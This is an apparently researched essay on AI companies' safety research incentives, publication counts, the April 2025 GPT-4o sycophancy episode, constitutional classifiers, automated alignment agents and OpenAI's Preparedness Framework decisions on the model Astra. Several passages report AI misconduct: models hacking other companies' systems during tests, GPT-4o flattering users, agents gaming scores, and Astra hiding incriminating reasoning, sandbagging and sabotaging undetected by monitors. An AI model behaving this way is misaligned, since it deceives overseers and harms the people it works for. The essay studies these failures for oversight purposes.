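The forecast for multi-agent safety was correct for at least the first eight months. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found very little company research up to March 2025 on the safety of AI agents, whether alone or in groups.

The incentives have changed since then. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had hacked into other companies' systems without permission. Delaney and colleagues had said that companies would have a more immediate reason to study power-seeking once their systems engaged in it. Hacking isn't necessarily power-seeking, but a company whose model has hacked another company now has strong legal and reputational reasons to study both.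 If incentives explain which problems companies study, the number of papers on hacking and power-seeking should rise sharply in late 2026 and 2027.

### Research on products in use

Delaney and colleagues left out research on systems that customers were already using, but Strauss and colleagues included it because a model's behaviour can change with its instructions, its software and the people who use it. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the original three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability.

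Strauss and colleagues found safety papers by first searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation". They then used an OpenAI language model to check the results and assign each paper to one of eight categories. For most comparisons, they divided the credit for a paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of the four authors was credited with half a paper.

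"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" reports that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and left most research on ethics and bias to universities. It describes this as a move towards pre-deployment work, meaning research on models before they are used commercially.

The classification somewhat exaggerates the move toward pre-deployment research. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment as pre-deployment and allowed each paper only one category. If the language model classified a study of sycophancy as alignment, the study counted as pre-deployment even if it examined a chatbot with millions of users. As a check, the researchers asked two language models what share of the papers substantially concerned products in use. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35% and were similar for companies and universities. The researchers also excluded system cards, the reports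 that companies publish with new models, so the count omits some of the companies' own testing.

They found that only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578) dealt with high-stakes deployment topics, after dividing the credit. The totals include all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. The matches come from a separate keyword search and were not checked by a language model. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

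| Topic | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
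| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.8 |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and on misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. The adoption condition would predict this, since invented facts harm customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. But medicine and finance account for much of the remaining gap, and that part may have nothing to do with commercial incentives, because universities have medical and business schools full of people who study these subjects.

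Companies published on sycophancy and persuasion almost as often as universities did, which is more surprising because a company that profits from engagement has an obvious reason to avoid these topics. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The comparison includes only six company papers, so a single large project could change it.

Keyword searches also pick up irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. Only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, probably because the word "financial" also appears in papers about predicting share prices. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a study of chatbots' advice to patients. If the percentage of safety papers within each topic was the same for companies and universities, these topics made up roughly 12% of companies' safety papers and 19% of universities'.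 The companies' share is still smaller, but it makes them look much less negligent than the 4% figure does.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to commercial incentives and partly to "x-risk" ideology, their term for a preoccupation with unlikely but catastrophic dangers from the model itself. Either could lead a company to study models in the laboratory and ignore products in use, and the paper counts can't show which one did. Commercial incentives also can't easily explain why universities, which don't sell chatbots, studied these topics only slightly more than companies did.

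Access to data is a better explanation for the universities. Companies have the conversation logs, incident reports and usage data needed to study deployed products. They have reasons to keep these records private, since a log that shows manipulation or bias could become evidence in a lawsuit. The research they do publish can also leave out large parts of their business. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues note that it covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not the businesses that build on its models.

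One proposal is to give verified academics limited samples of usage data and accredited auditors deeper access, with legal protection for companies that share the data. Researchers could then check, for example, whether an assistant optimised for engagement pushes its users towards addictive habits. At present, university researchers who want to study this have to recruit their own participants or rely on public chat logs.

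### Why publication counts mislead

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) found, to his surprise, that the share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI and, more slowly, at Google DeepMind. It was clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a Google language model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company.

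Readers quickly found problems with Finke's count. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that companies publish very little of the research that makes their leading models more capable, so nobody outside can work out what fraction of the total is about safety. Finke accepted that he needed a second version. He had already described the count as accurate but doubtfully related to what he wanted to know.

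All these studies have the same basic difficulty. The number of papers on a topic depends on how much work a company does and how readily it publishes the results:

papers = researcher-years × papers published per researcher-year

Suppose a company spends 60 researcher-years on human feedback and 40 on robustness. It publishes one paper for every two researcher-years of human feedback work, but only one for every ten of robustness work, because the details would help people attack its models. It ends up with 30 papers on human feedback and four on robustness, so robustness makes up about 12% of the papers even though it took 40% of the research time.

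Delaney and colleagues think secrecy may affect robustness more than most topics for this reason. A company may also withhold research that would help competitors or foreign governments, and some researchers don't bother to write a paper. Changes in secrecy can therefore look like changes in priorities. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the company was holding work back for competitive reasons and shifting from pure research towards its Gemini products.

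A paper can represent a week's work by one person or a year's work by 50. Citations give some idea of a paper's influence but very little of the effort behind it, and the counts can be wrong. Strauss and colleagues' citation totals seem to omit the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations by then. Their dataset contained only OpenAI's earlier announcement of the work, with no citations.

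The boundary between safety and capability research is unclear. The largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count includes RLHF, which Dai regards as product development. Someone who agreed with her would exclude many of those papers, which would make the companies look less committed to safety.

### Staff, computing and outside funding

Staff numbers should be a better measure of effort, but few reliable ones exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI for two years before leaving in April 2024, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and that about 16 remained by August. These figures are one former employee's estimate.

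In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), the columnist Parmy Olson attempted a broader count and wrote that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a secondhand summary, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI, while xAI reportedly had two or three.

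"Safety" in these figures could mean alignment research, policy or removing abusive accounts, so comparing OpenAI's 200 with Kokotajlo's 16 doesn't show that the company changed course. The total of 11,000 presumably also includes sales staff and lawyers, so safety researchers' share of all researchers would be higher than 3.4%. Even so, if the count is roughly right, a small share of these companies' employees work on safety.

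Data on how much computing power companies give to alignment research would be especially revealing, because alignment teams compete with product teams for the same chips. The best-known figure is still the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and reportedly never delivered.

Outside funding can support topics that companies neglect. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, has committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, a form of safety by design. Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google researchers, has raised $6.5 million to combine human and AI judgement in overseeing models, according to NDTV Profit.

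The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes the largest recent effort aimed specifically at alignment, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also funded it. OpenAI said it contributed because no single organisation would solve the hardest problems and independent teams should test different approaches.

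UK government funding for AI safety research may not last. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The first round cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop one leading AI system.

Company funding can steer outside researchers too. The AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Its suggested topics include making models better at defending computer systems without making them much better at cyberattacks. The research could be valuable, and researchers can propose other topics. But the credits are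 useful only for projects that involve training models, and they introduce researchers to a product the company sells.

### How to measure the effort

A company could answer most of these questions from its own records. The most useful figures would be the staff time and computing each project received, including projects that produced no paper. Researchers' requests for more of either, and the company's replies, would show which topics it had turned down. An outside auditor could sort the projects by topic, using the same definitions at every company, and publish the totals without revealing any methods. Work that served both safety and sales would need its own category, because counting it as only one can change the answer.

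Even perfect figures for one year wouldn't show that incentives had caused the pattern. Researchers would need to see what happened when the incentives changed, as they did when OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026. If OpenAI's spending on research into emotional reliance fell afterwards, while similar work continued at companies without ads, that would be much stronger evidence that commercial incentives steer research than any count of papers.

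## Whether research findings change what is released

A company can fund the right research and still ignore it when releasing a product. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published two explanations within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the events in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem and how completely OpenAI fixed it.

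### What OpenAI knew about sycophancy

Sycophancy was a familiar problem by 2025. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and later studies had shown that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's published rules for its models included not flattering users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two public sets of test questions on sycophancy. Running these tests on a candidate model would have cost very little compared with training it.

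OpenAI also had evidence about its own users. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes used ChatGPT the most. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

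One idea from the study was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

### The launch and the rollback

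OpenAI's product team had meanwhile become more interested in usage. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, says this was controversial among staff. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each of the changes, which also included better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

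Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. A version known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. OpenAI says the users who tried it seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI doesn't report usage figures for this version.

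The accounts differ more on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says that the testers who sensed a problem didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to continue conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this reporting is right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before launch. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but then the release process was losing important information.

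OpenAI went ahead with the update because users had reacted well to it, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It released the update over 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained about the model's absurd praise, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

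OpenAI said the restored version was more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the update from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that was still somewhat sycophantic.

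OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two explanations, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if A/B results were good and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative. This rule would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had applied it. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check of them.

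### Safer models and unhappy customers

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show how often the chatbot was the cause. The HH update was available for only a few days, so it can't account for all of them.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT group also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. ChatGPT also began encouraging users to take breaks, an idea from the 2024 study.

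OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived. Many customers disliked the change, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. This happened within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, or within days according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

In October Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A safety feature that reduced daily users by 1% would cancel a fifth of that gain. Altman said the same month that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

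OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had given the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and adjustable warmth after users complained about losing GPT-4o. The 0.1% understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was still about 100,000 people. Some of them objected to the newer models' safeguards, which were designed to discourage the close relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

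OpenAI continued to sell GPT-4o to developers. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, describes supporters still asking the company to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI plans to stop offering the oldest version of GPT-4o to developers on 23 October 2026.

Research eventually influenced these products, since GPT-5 was measurably safer in the situations researchers had worried about. But OpenAI also faced pressure to restore the warmth its users missed. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, so the newer models may have restored that warmth without losing the safety gains. OpenAI couldn't determine this from an A/B test based on approval and return visits.

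### Methods that reached products

Other research reached customers quickly, and InstructGPT was an early example. Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) in December 2022 and released Claude, which it trained with the paper's method, in March 2023. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons replace human judgements of harmfulness in reinforcement learning. The method would have appealed even to a company with little interest in safety, because it made training cheaper by removing the need for people to label harmful answers and gave Anthropic a list of rules that it could edit and publish.

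Constitutional classifiers are a harder test, because they cost money every time someone uses the product. These separate models check requests and answers and block those that would help someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. Their developers write down what is allowed and forbidden, have a language model generate examples of each, and train the classifiers on the examples. Mrinank Sharma, the first paper's lead author, resigned from Anthropic a year later.

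*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. Anthropic deployed similar classifiers with Claude Opus 4 that May. Its safety policy required stronger protection because the company couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

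A year after the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that screens every conversation with a quick check of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1% and the refusal rate at 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. A company that spent $100 million a year running its model would pay about $1 million for this protection instead of nearly $24 million. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the protected product, but they show researchers reducing the alignment tax after a method was already in use.

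OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason over written safety rules before it published the method. *Deliberative Alignment*, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, described the method in December 2024, the same month that OpenAI released the full version of o1. The model learns the text of the rules and then practises working out which ones apply before it answers. OpenAI reported that this made the model harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests. It is much easier to persuade a product team to adopt a safety method that reduces needless refusals than one that adds to them.

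Alignment audits also moved into the release process quickly. Anthropic researchers published their hidden-goal experiment in March 2025, and in May the system card for Claude Opus 4 included an alignment assessment. But developers can find a problem in an audit and still fail to fix it. In 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards but had not eliminated them. It had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the incidents don't show how the models would have behaved for ordinary customers.

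### Automated alignment researchers

If AI agents could find alignment methods cheaply, companies would have fewer reasons to leave problems unsolved. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported a first attempt in April. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for people trying to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was

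gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

The score is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student gets 75% but could reach 80% with perfect training. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Their best method also worked on mathematics, scoring 0.94, but did less well on coding, scoring 0.47. Anthropic then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The gain was only half a point, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic says the result may reflect a simple scoring method and the fact that it tried only one idea, but also warns that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

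A second study in August used harder checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

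gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. A low fraction on any one benchmark reduces the geometric mean sharply. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents.

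The best method for each problem beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. That comparison favors the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. For three of the seven problems that humans worked on, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general ability.

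The agents were cheap. They overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each would cost roughly $130, not counting the chips used for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

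Of the experiments in the two studies, the closest to a released product used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data on it in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic describes the scores as nearly matching, but the experimental model had 35% of the gap left, a quarter more than the released model's 28%.

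Neither study reports that any of these methods entered a released model. The comparison model was the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's normal training. In August Anthropic announced more research on production-grade models, but no deployment. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model would undergo.

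The agents' success depended on having benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that people struggle to check. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices, leading a company to release a dangerous model it believed was safe. Automated research is therefore likely to speed up work on problems companies can already measure, such as sycophancy, much more than work on problems nobody knows how to test for.

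### Patents and code as evidence of use

Older studies tried to measure the use of research on a much larger scale. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, identified 1,747 papers on responsible AI from 2015 to 2022. They checked whether US patents cited them and whether they had code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The last row of the table sums their figures.

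| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 4.8% | 47.4% |
| Privacy | 538 | 7.4% | 52.6% |
| Accountability | 318 | 2.8% | 41.5% |
| Explainability | 219 | 5.5% | 55.3% |
| Sustainability | 115 | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| All | 1,747 | 5.6% | 49.2% |

The few papers that patents cited were famous ones. They made up 5.6% of the total but received 37% of the academic citations.

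Patents take years to cite research, so recent papers had little chance of being cited. Septiandri and colleagues adjusted for this using survival analysis, which bases each year's citation rate only on the papers they could still follow. Suppose patents cite 5 of 100 papers in the first year, 40 of the rest are too new to follow further, and patents cite 5 of the remaining 55 in the second year. The estimated share still uncited is 0.95 × 50/55, or 86%, so about 14% are cited within two years, compared with a raw count of 10%. Even with this adjustment, papers typically took more than eight years to reach a patent, compared with about one year to reach a code repository.

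Septiandri and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that industry uses responsible AI papers less than other AI research. They report that about half of the responsible AI papers reached patents or repositories, compared with 16.9% of computer vision papers and 18.7% of language-processing papers. The repository figure is also a weak measure of adoption, because the typical paper had only one repository, which may hold the authors' own code. The researchers had also added papers to their collection because those papers had public code.

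*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion from a larger collection of more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations. It found that most AI companies published little or no responsible AI research, and that industry patents rarely built on it.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They cover a broader field than alignment, and largely a period before chatbots became major products. Patents would also miss most of the adoptions described above, because a company can change a reward signal or add a release test without patenting anything. Companies also patent ideas they never use.

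### What separates adopted findings from neglected ones

Cost matters, but the direct cost of a measure is often the smaller part. A break reminder, for example, is easy to build but may lead people to use the product less, so u in the adoption condition can be negative. Anthropic accepted nearly a quarter more computing for its first classifiers, while OpenAI released HH without running a sycophancy test that would have cost almost nothing.

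A ready-made test helps because it turns a researcher's worry into a number that can be weighed against other numbers. In April 2025, the expert testers had only an impression to set against the A/B test's figures. But public tests for sycophancy already existed, so a test isn't enough unless someone is required to run it and act on the result.

For research findings to change what is released, a named owner must have the authority to delay a launch. The people who disliked HH could object but couldn't stop it, and the researchers who proposed break reminders didn't know how strongly they were allowed to argue for them. By contrast, a published safety policy supported Anthropic's classifiers. Georgetown Law's list of unanswered questions about the April update includes who approved it.

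Fit with product goals probably best explains which findings changed what was released. Constitutional AI saved labelling work, and OpenAI's reasoning method reduced needless refusals. The classifiers made the product slightly worse for some customers, but without them Anthropic's own policy would have kept the company from selling its most capable model. Acting on the neglected findings about sycophancy and heavy use could have lowered the figures OpenAI's product team used to measure success.

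These are only a few cases, and companies are more likely to publicise the methods they adopt than the ones they drop. The conditions also overlap, because a method that suits the product easily finds an owner. The most informative comparison is between OpenAI before and after April 2025. The public tests for sycophancy were the same and cost no more to run, but flattery had become a public embarrassment, and within a week the company promised to make such problems a reason to block a launch. Break reminders also came only after reports of serious harm. Such publicity works only for failures that users notice. HH praised people so extravagantly that they complained within two days, whereas a model that flattered them more skilfully might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

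## How companies tie research to release decisions

After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had formal rules of this kind for much graver dangers. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which test results require a company to add safeguards or stop. They are the main way companies have tried to make release decisions depend on research findings, and they became expensive to follow in 2026.

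### From a finding to a release gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of rules the company first published in December 2023. OpenAI uses it to track three abilities of its models: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which the company defines as killing or seriously injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The danger must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to repair.

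OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the Critical threshold if it creates a danger with no real precedent. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to sell it.

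Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. They decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and experts can investigate further if the model scores that high. If a model is over the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains.

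Under rules like OpenAI's, a company needs alignment research to justify some releases. Once a model reaches OpenAI's High capability level for cyberattacks, the company requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself before using it widely in-house. Staff can argue that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it misbehaving, or that it lacks the ability or access to do much damage. Each argument needs its own evidence. Signs of deception in testing would count against a claim about the model's values. To support a claim about monitoring, testers might train an agent to misbehave and count how often the monitors catch it.

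These release requirements don't cover sycophancy. OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and nothing in the framework would have stopped that release. In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, saying that it didn't meet the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society.

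OpenAI also gives no number for how small a risk must be before it counts as sufficiently minimised. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that without a stated level of assurance the framework isn't much of a commitment. It also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

### Who advises and who decides

A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports. It can recommend a release, ask for more testing or call for stronger safeguards, and its recommendations are supposed to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision. He can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding it.

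The chief executive, who is responsible for the company's revenue, also chooses the advisers for one-year terms and controls the budget for the safeguards they recommend. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. But directors need to know about a disagreement to use that power, and the people below them may prefer to settle it quietly. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation, subject to some limits, which makes it harder to overrule the advisers in secret.

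OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for each major release, which it does mainly in system cards. A company that has to publish a serious finding when it releases a product risks embarrassment if it ignored that finding. But OpenAI writes the cards itself and can leave out details for safety or to protect its intellectual property.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

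In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before. Astra was not involved in the July break-in.

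A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it didn't announce a rewrite until 18 August. In the meantime, it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

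OpenAI was writing the rule while applying it, so the facts fit both a favorable and a critical account of what it did. A defender could say that the model was suspected, but not confirmed, to be Critical, and that the company specified the missing safeguards as soon as it needed them. A critic could say that OpenAI replaced a promised halt with a partial pause.

After further testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously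 unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser test, it built a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it.

This classification obliged OpenAI to spend money and limit its product, which is reasonable evidence that the tests had some authority. But it also had commercial value, because an official finding that a security tool breaks into well-defended systems is strong advertising for it.

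The company then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient against both malicious users and the model itself. Two of its comparisons were:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cybersecurity requests designed to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard or impossible task | 56% | 0% |

Astra let through about a fifth as many forbidden requests as Sol, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone because separate filters and account checks should stop some of them.

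OpenAI based the break-in test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity test and left tempting targets nearby. Zero break-in attempts is an impressive result, but zero in 100 independent tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model could also have left the targets alone because it recognised the test.

On release day, 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

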